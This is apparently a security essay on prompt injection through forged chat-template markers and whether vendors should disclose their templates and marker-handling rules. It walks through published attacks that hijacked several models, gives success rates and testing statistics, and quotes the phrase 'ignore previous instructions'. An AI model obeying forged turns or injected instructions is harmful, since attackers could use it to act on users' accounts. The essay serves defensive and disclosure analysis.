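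These results refute the argument's conclusion as it stands. Outsiders with ordinary API access showed that several leading models were at serious risk, and a deployer could do the same for its own product, because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists however the tester came up with the markers. Without the template, though, a deployer can't easily show that its risk is low, since a failed attack may only mean that the tester guessed the wrong markers.

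### The attacker's freedom in these tests

The success rates come from what Edelman and colleagues call a permissive threat model, in which the attacker could put any characters into a tool result and none were escaped. Real tools are often stricter. AgentDojo normally presents tool results in YAML, which changes how line breaks and quotation marks appear, so a forged turn no longer looks quite like a real one.

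The researchers repeated the test on two models under stricter conditions. With YAML, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4, with a ratio of 86.6%, but not on Claude Opus 5. With JSON in which line breaks and quotation marks were escaped, it worked on both, with ratios of 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Claude Opus 5. So OpenAI's old advice to put untrusted data in formats like these was not enough to protect GPT-5.4 against this attack.

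For Claude Opus 5, the choice between YAML and JSON determined whether an attack failed or usually worked. The deployer, not the vendor, makes that choice, so it can test both formats without knowing anything about the template. It should also test the rest of its own software. Edelman and colleagues found an injection flaw in the program that runs AgentDojo's tests. The flaw would have let them attack more than 60% of all task pairs before the agent did anything, but they didn't use it in their attacks. A deployer that reused the program without noticing the flaw might blame the model for it.

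### Why plain-language tests are not enough

Deployers can test injections in ordinary language without a template, but relying on those tests alone is risky. Edelman and colleagues showed why in an experiment that asked models whether a particular snippet of a conversation came from a tool. In some conversations, the content was misleading, such as a user's request pasted into a tool result with no markers. In others, the text came from random web pages and had forged markers around it, so the content gave no clue to its source.

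Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about misleading content but failed when the researchers forged the structure. GPT-5.4 was wrong about content more often. The results depended on how the researchers worded the question, so they are a poor basis for ranking models. Still, someone who tested Gemini 3.6 Flash only with plain-language injections could greatly overestimate its resistance to injection.

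Training can produce the same gap. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, which had been wrong about every attack of both kinds, to resist misleading content. It then answered correctly on every new attack of that kind, but it was still wrong every time an attack forged markers in Qwen's own format. It was right 36.2% of the time when the forged markers were in other formats.

The difference between Qwen's format and the others supports the case for disclosure. A tester with only borrowed formats would have seen partial resistance, but the model had none against its real format. The experiment covers a single model and measured whether it could identify who wrote a piece of text, not whether an attacker could hijack the model. But if a vendor trained its model mainly against plain-language attacks, its customers should worry about this pattern.

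### Whether the closed APIs encoded the markers as text

Edelman and colleagues write that their forged markers reached the models as ordinary text, because the tokenizer splits any marker that appears in a tool result. They appear to have assumed this for the closed models. They explain how modern chat templates are supposed to work and cite OpenAI's 2023 description of ChatML, but they describe no test of how OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's servers handled the markers.

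The assumption is reasonable, and it holds on any server if the imitation markers don't match the vendor's current ones, because the tokenizer then has no reserved ids to convert them into. It is doubtful if an imitation happens to be exact. A server with an unsafe handling rule would then have converted the imitation into control tokens, and the researchers would have mistaken a flaw in the server for a flaw in the model.

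An attack that uses fake control markers may work because the server converts them into control tokens, or because the model responds to ordinary text that resembles a marker. A deployer can measure the attack's success rate without knowing which is happening, but the right response depends on the cause. If the server converts the markers, the deployer can complain to the vendor and filter those exact strings in the meantime. If the model is responding to similar-looking text, that filter will miss slightly different spellings. A published rule for how the server handles markers would tell the deployer which case applies.

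If the assumption is correct, the results seem to conflict with those of Zhan and colleagues, who found that encoding markers as ordinary text cut attack success by at least 39 points on three of four open-weight model families. Edelman and colleagues attribute the difference to implementation and claim that the attack still works on modern models if the attacker builds it correctly.

The two sets of results are compatible for other reasons too. Zhan and colleagues compared the same attack with and without control tokens, but nobody has made that comparison on the closed models. Real control tokens might make GPT-5.4 even easier to fool, but the success rate is already 100%, so it couldn't show an increase. The attacks also differed. The raw-token experiments mainly used one fixed block of forged markers per model family. When the researchers searched for better spellings, they recovered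 most of the lost success without any reserved ids.

The results may also depend on the model. Only Qwen3-8B usually obeyed a forged turn in ordinary encoding, and it did so much less often when the researchers switched off its reasoning. If the leading closed models also infer from the text that a new turn has begun, they would be vulnerable for the same reason. This is conjecture, because the experiments on closed models didn't vary the reasoning.

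Together, the two studies show that deployers can't replace testing with a vendor's rule for handling marker text. A vendor might accurately report that it encodes all marker text as ordinary text, and its model might still follow instructions in a forged user message nearly every time.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose that a deployer runs 300 attacks on its email assistant and none succeeds. If each attack independently has the same probability p of success, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

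p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the deployer can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. As a shortcut, it can divide three by the number of trials. To get the bound down to 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 attacks without a success.

Whether a 1% success rate for injections is low enough depends on how often attackers can try. An attacker who sends 100 emails, each with a 1% chance of hijacking the assistant, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

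The bound applies only to the kind of attack in the sample. On GLM-4.5, the plain attack failed in all 1,054 cases, and Chang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 0.4% for its success rate. That interval is accurate for plain attacks, but when the attack forged markers from GLM-4.5's own template, it succeeded 57.2% of the time, more than 100 times the interval's upper end.

A deployer that doesn't know the template could spread its 300 attacks over ten formats, with 30 for each. If all 30 attacks in a format fail, the deployer can be 95% confident only that the success rate for that format is below about 9.5%. A low average across the ten formats wouldn't be enough, because an attacker who finds the best format will keep using it. To be 95% confident that all ten success rates are below 1%, the deployer would need about 530 failed attacks per format, or 5,300 in total,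 with no successes. The vendor's real format might still not be among the ten.

A published template would ensure that a deployer's tests included the most obvious format, and the deployer could devote most of its trials to it. Other formats would still matter, because for some models the best attack may use a borrowed format or no markers at all.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Running the same 30 emails ten times each gives less assurance than running 300 different ones, because the repeats only measure how the model varies on those 30. When Zhan and colleagues repeated identical runs, with settings meant to make the model always choose the most likely token, between 0.8% and 23.7% of individual outcomes changed. A single failure on an email is therefore weak evidence that the model would fail on it again.

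Test results can also go out of date. The vendor could replace the model, edit the template, change the handling rule or add a hidden system message, and the old trials would no longer describe the current service. If the vendor announced such changes, the deployer could rerun its tests after each one. Otherwise it has to test on a schedule, and a new weakness could go unnoticed until the next run.

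### What system cards offer instead

Vendors of closed models publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests, and these now commonly include results on prompt injection. In principle, such results could be better for a deployer than a published template, because the vendor knows its markers and handling rule and can run the strongest forged-marker attacks itself. If the vendor reported how often those attacks succeed, a deployer that trusted the report wouldn't need to know the markers.

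The system cards for Anthropic's recent models regularly cover prompt injection. Anthropic introduced its newest models on November 9 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the guide to their system card in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a section on prompt injection in agentic systems. In the card for the previous version, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called it the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. That ranking helps a customer decide whether to upgrade from an older Claude model, but a deployer can't use it to work out how likely somebody is to hijack its email assistant.

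An actual rate is more informative. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the system card for Claude Fable 5, attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the chance for each attempt, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who made 200 attempts would still have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts on the same scenario are unlikely to be independent, so a deployer would also want to know the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

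Results can also differ within a single card. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. It accepts that Anthropic disclosed this, but objects that Anthropic did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. It also reports comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The Mythos 5 finding doesn't necessarily contradict the improvement on coding tasks, because a model can get better at resisting one kind of attack and worse at another. A deployer that builds an email assistant should therefore give little weight to a result for coding agents.

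OpenAI's results also depend on how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks made directly in a chat and higher rates for those that came through tools and external content. The higher rates are more relevant to an email assistant, because most of the danger to it comes through its tools.

On September 9, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning concerns alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour by the model itself, but it applies equally well to injection tests.

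Two honest assessments of a model's robustness to prompt injection can differ widely. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for its system card, and Edelman and colleagues later fooled it in every trial of their simple test. A vendor chooses the attacks and sets up the agent for its own tests, and outsiders may choose better attacks or a weaker agent.

Safeguards outside the model complicate the comparison further. Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 discusses probes that flag injected instructions. They built similar probes for two open-weight models, which caught more than 99% of successful role-spoofing attacks with no false alarms in their test data. A customer of a closed API can't add such a probe because it can't access the model's internal activations. If the vendor runs one, the customer needs to know whether the published success rate was measured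 with the probe on, and whether the customer's own requests pass through it.

To apply a card's results to its own product, a deployer would need to know whether the tests included forged markers in the model's real format, and whether those markers arrived in tool results or user messages. It would also need to know which safeguards were running and whether the rate is for single attempts or for repeated attempts by a persistent attacker. A vendor could answer these questions without publishing its template.

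## What the norms of software security suggest

Long before language models, software engineers developed two norms for disclosing security information, which people often confuse. Under open design, a system's protection should not depend on keeping its workings secret. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately, gives the vendor time to fix it, and then publishes.

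In a draft for internet engineers, Bellovin and Bush used the first norm to defend the second. They argued that outlawing discussion of vulnerabilities is dangerous, and quoted an 1883 rule about cipher design. They may well be right about discussion, but the rule is only a reason to build ciphers that stay secure when their design is public. It doesn't settle how soon someone who finds a vulnerability in a finished product should tell the public.

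A chat template falls under open design, because it is part of how the service normally works and the vendor has nothing to repair before publishing it. A server that turns marker text in a stranger's email into control tokens has a flaw, so vulnerability disclosure applies. The rule for handling marker text could fall under either norm. The statement "We encode marker text as ordinary text" is documentation. But if a vendor finds, while writing down its rule, that tool results can produce control tokens, it has found a vulnerability and should fix it before describing it.

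### Open design

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. One was that a system must remain secure even if the enemy stole it, as long as the key stayed secret. Designers who follow this principle assume that the enemy has the system, but the principle doesn't oblige anyone to disclose it.

Saltzer and Schroeder stated a stronger version for computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Friday Star Wars* (2005), begins "The design should not be secret." Protection should rest on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a design. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check the system before relying on it.

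The deployer of the email assistant is such a sceptical user. It is about to connect somebody else's model to its customers' mailboxes, and it wants to check for itself how a customer's request is separated from a stranger's email.

In its guidance on servers, NIST, the US standards agency, similarly advises that security should not depend on "the secrecy of the implementation or its components". Harbeck and Young quote this advice in a series on mainframe security.

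The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the kinds of mistakes that lead to vulnerabilities, includes reliance on secrecy. CWE's *Reliance on Security Through Obscurity* advises designers to ask whether knowing the design would be enough to break it, and warns that motivated attackers can afford to reverse-engineer a product. It accepts obscurity as one small part of a layered defence, since obscurity makes more work for an attacker. An essay from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, argues that obscurity works in many cases and that publishing exploits to force a fix often harms the public, but it still advises vendors not to make secrecy their primary protection.

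A vendor can keep its template private without breaking NIST's or CWE's rule, provided that its security doesn't depend on the template staying secret. Customers can't tell from the vendor's silence whether it does. The vendor might encode all marker text safely and never have written up its format, or it might be safe only because nobody has guessed its markers yet.

### A design without a key

A good key is secret, differs from one user to the next, and is easy to replace. A template may be secret, but all customers of a model share the same one, and the vendor can't quickly replace it if it leaks because the model learned the format in training. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the template is part of the system, and a prudent vendor should assume that attackers will get hold of it.

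Kerckhoffs wanted a cipher that would still protect the message after the enemy had captured everything except the key. The analogy with language models is imperfect because it is hard to say what would remain secret if a vendor published everything about its model's input. The deployer's API key protects only its account, and a stranger doesn't need that key to send an email that the model will read.

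No current model is secure in Kerckhoffs's sense, which requires a system to stay secure even when attackers know how it works. Chang and colleagues hijacked GLM-4.5 using its template, and Edelman and colleagues fooled GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 without having those models' templates.

The handling of reserved token ids can meet the standard, though. Anyone can look up the ids that Mistral's library puts around a user's message, but knowing them doesn't help someone who can only send text. In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder define a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right of access. A reserved id is such a ticket on a server that sanitizes properly, so publishing its number does no damage. The weakness is in the model, which may respond to text that closely imitates a reserved token as if it were the real one.

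Open design is therefore a strong argument against a server that is safe only while its markers stay secret, because such a server is defective whether or not anyone publishes the template. The principle is a weaker argument for publishing the template of a model that obeys convincing imitations of the markers. Publication could remove some protection, perhaps only a little, from a system with no reliable defense. Whether that protection is worth keeping depends on how much attackers would gain from publication compared with deployers.

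### Markers that work like keys

Suppose a vendor replaced its fixed markers with random ones. At the start of each session, the server would generate a string of 16 hexadecimal digits and put it in every genuine turn marker. The vendor could then publish the whole template except for those digits, which would serve as the key.

There are N = 16¹⁶ possible strings, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. An attacker who makes g guesses has at most a g/N chance of guessing the right one. A million forged emails, with one guess in each, would have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of containing a correct marker. Reusing an email with an old session's string would also fail, because the next session has a different string.

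TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, has relied on a similar method for decades. When two computers open a connection, they number their data from a starting value that an outsider shouldn't be able to guess. CWE uses these numbers as its example of reliance on obscurity. Many implementations used predictable values, and attackers who guessed or intercepted them could hijack connections.

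Random markers would have to be unpredictable and kept secret from attackers, which may be difficult when the model can read them and be led to repeat them. In November 2026, a vulnerability record described how users of an OpsTree monitoring product could get its assistant to reveal its hidden system prompt. The assistant might also have revealed any session marker in that prompt.

A bigger problem than leakage is that a language model has no built-in way to check the string exactly. A TCP implementation compares numbers and can reject a packet if its number is wrong. A language model would have to learn that only the marker with this session's digits counts, and that a marker with other digits, or a paragraph that sounds just like the user, does not. Ye and colleagues found that the models they studied relied heavily on style, and a random string would not change the style of the text around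 it. Developers might be able to train a model to accept only the correct marker, but the training would then make the system secure, with the random string as an aid.

A vendor would also gain little from this idea over proper sanitizing. If untrusted text can never become a reserved id, knowing the real marker doesn't let anyone forge it. The idea is more useful to deployers, who can't create reserved ids through an API that accepts only text. Without any information from the vendor, a deployer could wrap each email in delimiters containing a fresh random string and tell the model that everything between them is data. But the delimiters would be ordinary text, so the deployer would still have to test whether the model treated the enclosed text as data.

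### Why database vendors publish escaping rules

Karpathy compared forged control tokens to SQL injection, and database vendors openly document the characters that make SQL injection possible. In standard SQL, a quotation mark ends a piece of text, so a program that doesn't account for this breaks when a customer called O'Brien signs up. Programmers can fix this by doubling the quotation mark. By default, MySQL also treats a backslash inside text as the start of an escape sequence, while current versions of PostgreSQL treat it as an ordinary character. A programmer who applied one product's rules to the other could damage data or leave a security vulnerability.

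A database vendor would gain very little by hiding its rules for escaping special characters. Programmers need to know the syntax to write queries, so attackers will know it too. Hiding the rules would hurt honest programmers most, because their software would fail on ordinary names such as O'Brien. This reasoning is weaker for closed models, because deployers send a list of messages and rarely need to write control tokens.

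Deployers need to know the input format to follow standard security advice. CWE's entry on prompt injection, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, recommends validating input to keep out "LLM-specific syntax", such as markup tags. It also recommends that testers adapt known attacks to the particular model or system. Only deployers of open-weight models can look up what they need for both.

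Database vendors also offer parameterized queries, which are better than escaping. A programmer who uses one doesn't need a list of dangerous characters, only the assurance that the database will never treat the customer's name as part of the command. The equivalent for a closed model is a published rule that text in a message never becomes a control token, for every role and every marker. The database analogy therefore supports disclosing the rule more strongly than disclosing the template.

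### Where the comparison with SQL breaks down

On December 8, 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns against taking the comparison too far. It argues that parameterized queries work because a database handles instructions and data differently. The database engine carries out instructions, while it stores data or uses it in a query. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far.

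In David C's example, a recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. A database would store the instruction as text, but the model may act on it because it has no built-in distinction between the recruiter's request and the candidate's document. Developers can train a model to prefer instructions or mark which parts of the input are data, but these methods only add the distinction to a technology that wasn't built with it. David C concludes that developers may never be able to fully prevent prompt injection in the way that parameterized queries prevent SQL injection.

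He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its special privileges by someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so he thinks companies should limit what it can do when confused. He commends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The email assistant could then no longer forward messages after reading one from a stranger. He also suggests logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts to perfect an attack. If no safeguard can reduce the risk far enough, he says the company should consider not using a language model for the task.

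David C is right about instructions in plain language, but his account leaves out the tokenizer. Software that converts marker strings in untrusted text into reserved ids makes the classic injection mistake, and Mistral's library shows that the classic remedy works on it. Karpathy was comparing this step to SQL injection, whereas David C was writing about how the model responds to the tokens it then receives. A vendor can honestly promise that untrusted text will never become a control token, but not that its model will never obey a forged turn.

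The same division applies to filters. David C advises caution about blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. A model's exact markers, in contrast, form a short list. A deployer with that list could block every marker on it, though the filter would still miss imitations.

The history of SQL injection also suggests that vendors should pair warnings about markers with safe defaults. According to David C, these attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases but few were protected. A decade of breaches then led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare. Escaping rules had been documented all along, but programmers became much safer when their tools protected them by default.

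### Servers that crashed

Coordinated disclosure has more formal rules than open design. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 sets out how vendors should receive reports and tell customers about fixes. Finders often set a deadline because a vendor could otherwise stay silent indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to produce a fix under the policy it announced in July 2025. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. As a trial, the team also began announcing each report within about a week of making it, naming the product but not describing the flaw.

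The clearest test of this norm on control tokens is *Token Injection*, a talk by Ding, Xu and colleagues at Black Hat Europe in December 2025. They studied servers for models that accept images or video as well as text. These models use control tokens as placeholders for attached files. The researchers sent text that spelled out the placeholders but attached no files. The server converted the text into control tokens, then tried to process a file that didn't exist.

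A single request could crash vLLM or Ollama. With TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's open-source server, the first request corrupted the server's state and the second crashed the process running on the GPU. The researchers also list hosted services as affected, including Microsoft Azure, Google's Vertex AI and NVIDIA's NIM. They reported the problem in July and August 2025, and their slides give the outcome of each report.

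| Recipient | Reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google | July 2025 | Fixed |
| Microsoft, NVIDIA | August 2025 | Fixed |
| vLLM | August 2025 | Fixed |
| SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Hugging Face's TGI, Ollama | August 2025 | No response |
| MLX | August 2025 | Not a vulnerability |
| Meta | August 2025 | Attackers only deny service to themselves |

By the time of the talk, the researchers had given the vendors more than 90 days, about as long as Project Zero would. Three of the four large companies fixed the problem, but only one of the six open-source projects did. NVIDIA is in both groups, since it fixed the problem in one place but didn't answer the report about TensorRT-LLM. Meta's reply would be reasonable for a service that runs a separate process for each customer, but poor for one where a single crash interrupts hundreds of other people.

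In its abstract, the Black Hat talk *Token Injection* (2025) also claims that such tokens can manipulate a model's output, but the claims in its slides are more modest. The team built a tool that automatically tried many inputs to find ways to read or alter other users' conversations, and it found none. They note that this was an external test and call for deeper research.

Ding and colleagues' remedy was to sanitize special tokens. They report that practically no open-source model has the protective option in Hugging Face's library turned on, and that serving software fails to start when it is on. The Qwen team gave up its safe default because of similar compatibility problems. No single vendor could fix this in response to a bug report, because software from several organisations relies on the unsafe behaviour.

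The disclosure norm suited these crashes because everyone could agree on what had happened and what would count as a fix. That is harder when a model obeys forged user messages. If retraining cuts the attack's success rate from 45% to 10%, it isn't obvious whether the vendor has fixed the flaw or whether the finder should still publish. A server that converts typed markers into reserved token ids is much more like the crashes, because it either does this or doesn't, and the vendor can change it without retraining anything.

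### A name for the weakness

Security teams use the CWE catalogue to label the underlying mistake when they report a vulnerability. *Hijacking AI Agents with Special Token Injection (STI)* (Shala, 2025), presented at DEF CON, compared forged control tokens to the software bugs of the early 2000s. On December 11 that year, *Improper Neutralization of Reserved Special Tokens in AI Instruction Streams*, a submission posted by the GitHub user stevechristeycoley (2025), proposed a new CWE entry based on the same attack.

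The submission follows a message through the template and the tokenizer, and attributes the mistake to software that doesn't filter or escape reserved tokens. It warns that developers may think of these tokens as internal to the model and assume that users can't introduce them. The possible results include false system instructions and unauthorised tool calls.

A separate entry would let a customer ask a vendor whether it had eliminated this particular weakness and expect a yes or no. The existing entry on prompt injection is too broad for that, because it covers both plain-language instructions, which nobody knows how to neutralise completely, and special tags, which programmers can neutralise. The argument against a separate entry is that CWE already has general entries that fit. One covers software that lets control sequences through to another component. Another, on missing or incorrect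 escaping, describes a structured message that loses its intended structure, which is what happens when the model treats a forged marker as genuine.

CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* listed four weaknesses specific to AI in April 2026, none of them about reserved tokens. It also noted that people still find it hard to separate common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. CAPEC, a sister catalogue, classifies attack patterns, so an entry there would describe what the attacker does, while an entry in CWE would describe the programmer's mistake. Version 5.0 of CWE added 16 weaknesses on October 28, 2026, according to CWE's *News & Events* (2026). CWE's comparison of the old and new versions lists no change to the membership of the AI-specific group, so if the programme has accepted the proposal, it has placed the entry outside that group.

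Vendors have begun to publish records of flaws that look closely related. In October 2026, GitLab fixed a flaw in how its software assembled the conversation for an AI agent. GCVE, a vulnerability database, attributes it to special elements that GitLab had not neutralised. A logged-in user could have planted instructions that made the agent run commands in other users' names.

Amazon disclosed a similar problem on November 25, 2026, in Kiro Web, a hosted programming tool. The tool didn't sanitize content that mixed data with "markup elements". With certain models, including GLM-5, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3-coder-next, an outsider could run commands in a customer's development environment if the agent repeated the outsider's text. Zhan and colleagues had found unprotected tool-protocol markers in earlier models from the same three developers. Plausibly, the agent repeated a forged tool call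 and the software around it carried the call out, but Amazon's record doesn't confirm this. If so, encoding the incoming text safely might not have been enough, because the model would have written the dangerous marker itself.

The Kiro record is a good example of vulnerability disclosure without open design. Amazon fixed the flaw, named the models and the affected period (May 18 to October 30), and told customers that they didn't need to do anything. But the record leaves out which elements caused the flaw and how Kiro handles them now.

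Counting the vulnerabilities labelled as prompt injection would be a poor way to measure how common it is, because the labels may be unreliable. One database lists 32 vulnerabilities under CWE's prompt-injection entry, but one of them is a flaw in IBM's operating system. Its description is about a library call and doesn't mention a language model.

### Which reports vendors accept

A finder can only coordinate with a vendor that considers the problem a flaw. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports, show which problems vendors consider flaws. When OpenAI launched its programme in April 2023, it excluded problems with the content of prompts and responses unless they also had a verifiable effect on the security of a service. The bounty Google launched for AI products in October 2025 similarly excluded attacks that only got a model to produce unwanted content, but offered to pay for those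 that made a product take harmful actions on a victim's account or leak private data.

Under those terms, a researcher who used a forged marker to make an email assistant forward a stranger's inbox would have had a good claim. Someone who showed only that an API turned marker text into control tokens might not have had one, even though the finding would matter to every deployer on the API. Carlini's report about the end-of-text marker was similar, and OpenAI didn't consider it worrying.

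*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a broader system for reporting flaws in AI. Researchers would use a standard report form, and developers would accept more kinds of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who looked for them in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to every developer whose systems might have the same problem. Sharing reports would be particularly useful for forged turns, because the attack by Edelman and colleagues worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a report to one company would have left the others' customers exposed.

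A published handling rule would simplify many of these reports. Someone who finds that an API converts marker text into control tokens now has to persuade the vendor that this is dangerous, which may mean building a working attack. If the vendor had promised to encode such text as ordinary text, the finder would only have to show that the API doesn't do so.

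## Whether disclosure would help attackers more than deployers

A vendor could argue that publishing its template would help attackers more than deployers. Some models resist injections in every other format but obey forged turns in their own, as GLM-4.5 did in tests by Chang and colleagues. The exact format can therefore be very useful to an attacker, and while the vendor keeps it private, only attackers with the skill and patience to work it out will have it. Deployers would gain much less from publication, because only the vendor can retrain the model or change the tokenizer. Publication is also hard to reverse, whereas a vendor that stays silent can always publish later. After OpenAI stopped maintaining its description of ChatML, a developer's copy stayed online.

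Research on ordinary software supports part of this. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed vulnerabilities with attacks on those that received limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the potential targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. But the study was about vulnerabilities, and a template isn't in itself a vulnerability. The results apply most directly to a service that turns marker text into control tokens, because publishing the markers would amount to disclosing an unfixed vulnerability.

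### Swire's two questions

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) asked separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. He used this distinction to reconcile two contradictory slogans, the programmers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships."

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
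|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets | Information sharing |

The vendor argues as if the template were a military secret. Someone who wants it published could reply that it is more like open source, or at least like information sharing, where disclosure helps both attackers and deployers a lot and the case for it depends on who gains more.

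Swire explains the difference between armies and software by saying that attackers of software get more attempts. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. It works well against the first trespasser, but anyone who survives it, or watches a friend fall in, will walk around it next time. In a reply to a critic on the Full Disclosure mailing list, Swire wrote that computer security is different because there are many attacks, and attackers learn from each one and communicate with each other.

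Closed APIs mostly fit this description. Someone who wants to hijack the email assistant can open an account with the same vendor, build a rough copy of the product and try thousands of emails on it without the deployer noticing. Swire made a similar point about packaged software, where a hacker with many copies doesn't mind if a few freeze.

A vendor has an advantage over makers of packaged software because it can monitor traffic and close suspicious accounts. But determined outsiders can still get a lot of access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI laboratories had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The laboratories wanted to copy Claude's abilities, not find injections, but someone testing forged turns would need only a tiny fraction of that access.

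An attacker can learn by probing which forged markers work without learning the vendor's real ones. If the service turns marker text into control tokens, a correct guess may show up in the token count the API reports. If the service encodes all marker text as ordinary text, a correct guess looks much like a wrong one, but the attacker also gains less from it because it can't produce a control token. Secrecy is therefore least reliable for services that convert marker text into control tokens, which is also where the markers are most dangerous. The attacker still has to guess the right spelling, though, and that could take a long time if the spelling is unusual.

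### How much the exact format adds

A simple calculation shows what the vendor's argument depends on. Suppose that a share a of attackers would have the format even without disclosure. Let s₁ be the success rate of attacks that use it and s₀ the success rate of the best attacks that don't. The average success rate is then

a·s₁ + (1 − a)·s₀

After disclosure every attacker has the format, but deployers use the same information to stop a share q of the attacks that would have succeeded, which leaves a success rate of (1 − q)·s₁. Disclosure therefore lowers the average if

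q > (1 − a)(1 − s₀/s₁)

If no attacker has the format beforehand (a = 0), this threshold is 99.5% for GLM-4.5 and 20% for Kimi K2, based on the rates that Chang and colleagues measured with each model's own template and with the best borrowed one. No deployer could count on stopping 99.5% of attacks, but stopping 20% seems achievable, at least where a filter for the exact markers works. If nine in ten attackers already had the format, the threshold for GLM-4.5 would fall to about 10%.

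The calculation leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. Easier attacks may attract more people, increasing the number of attacks. But a vendor that expects to publish its format has a reason to make the model more robust first, which would lower s₁ for every attacker.

### How formats become known

Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) assumed in *MetaBreak* that undisclosed templates keep attackers from putting control tokens directly into proprietary chatbots, but they did not assume this for web APIs. The assumption is reasonable for markers that have never appeared in public. A user on OpenAI's forum said ChatGPT had such markers. If so, neither the saved description of ChatML nor OpenAI's public tokenizer would give an attacker the full list.

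Even so, attackers who want to guess a closed format can start from ChatML, harmony, the sample in OpenAI's 2024 draft of the Model Spec, the two marker ids in Microsoft's guide, and the templates of open models from Google and xAI. None of this proves what the current closed models use, but a vendor that reuses parts of an old format has already disclosed those parts.

Formats could also leak by accident. In late March 2026 Anthropic released internal source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, by including the wrong file in a software package. Within 24 hours, according to the security company Trend Micro, criminals had set up fake copies of the leaked code that installed password-stealing malware. Claude Code runs on the customer's machine, so the leak need not have exposed the template, which Anthropic can apply on its servers. The leak is evidence that a trivial mistake can expose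 an AI company's internal files, but not that a closed template has leaked.

Once one attacker learns a format, others may soon learn it too. Swire gave the example of video games, whose players post hidden tricks and cheat codes online almost as soon as a game comes out. A forged marker is just as easy to share, because it is a short piece of text that works even for people who don't understand it.

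The share of attackers who already have a usable format is probably well above zero for models with close open-weight relatives, but may be near zero for a model with entirely new markers. The share will tend to rise the longer the format stays in use.

### When openness helps both sides equally

Ross Anderson's 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* starts from the finding that, after testers have spent t hours finding and removing bugs in a large program, the chance that the next test causes a security failure is about K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code.

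Suppose that keeping the design secret makes each bug λ times harder to find. If this slows down attackers but not the testers, the failure rate falls to K/(λt), and secrecy has helped. But if the testers also work without the design, their t hours achieve only as much as t/λ hours would have. The failure rate is then

K / (λ · t/λ) = K/t

which is the same as for an open system. Secrecy has slowed both sides equally and made no difference.

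Anderson's result depends on who does the testing. The vendor of a closed model knows its own template, so its testers work at full speed while attackers have to guess. Secrecy therefore helps with flaws in the model and the server. But no vendor tests what a particular email assistant does after it reads a forged turn, or whether the deployer's software properly escapes a stranger's text. Only the deployer will test for those flaws, and it knows no more about the format than the attacker does. For these flaws, the two λs cancel, so secrecy gives no protection.

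Anderson also considered products that insiders test first with full access and outsiders test later without it. He argued that with tens of thousands of outside testers, the outsiders' total effort soon far exceeds the insiders', even if λ is 100. This may be less true of AI models, because the formula assumes that testers remove the bugs they find, while a deployer that discovers a weakness in a model can only report it and work around it.

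Vendors don't always fix the flaws reported to them. Anderson cited a study which found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. His own team found that vendors often kept quiet about flaws until publicity forced them to act. One vendor spent an entire nine-month grace period arguing internally about which department was to blame. A published format would make such delays more awkward for an AI vendor, because any customer could repeat the test.

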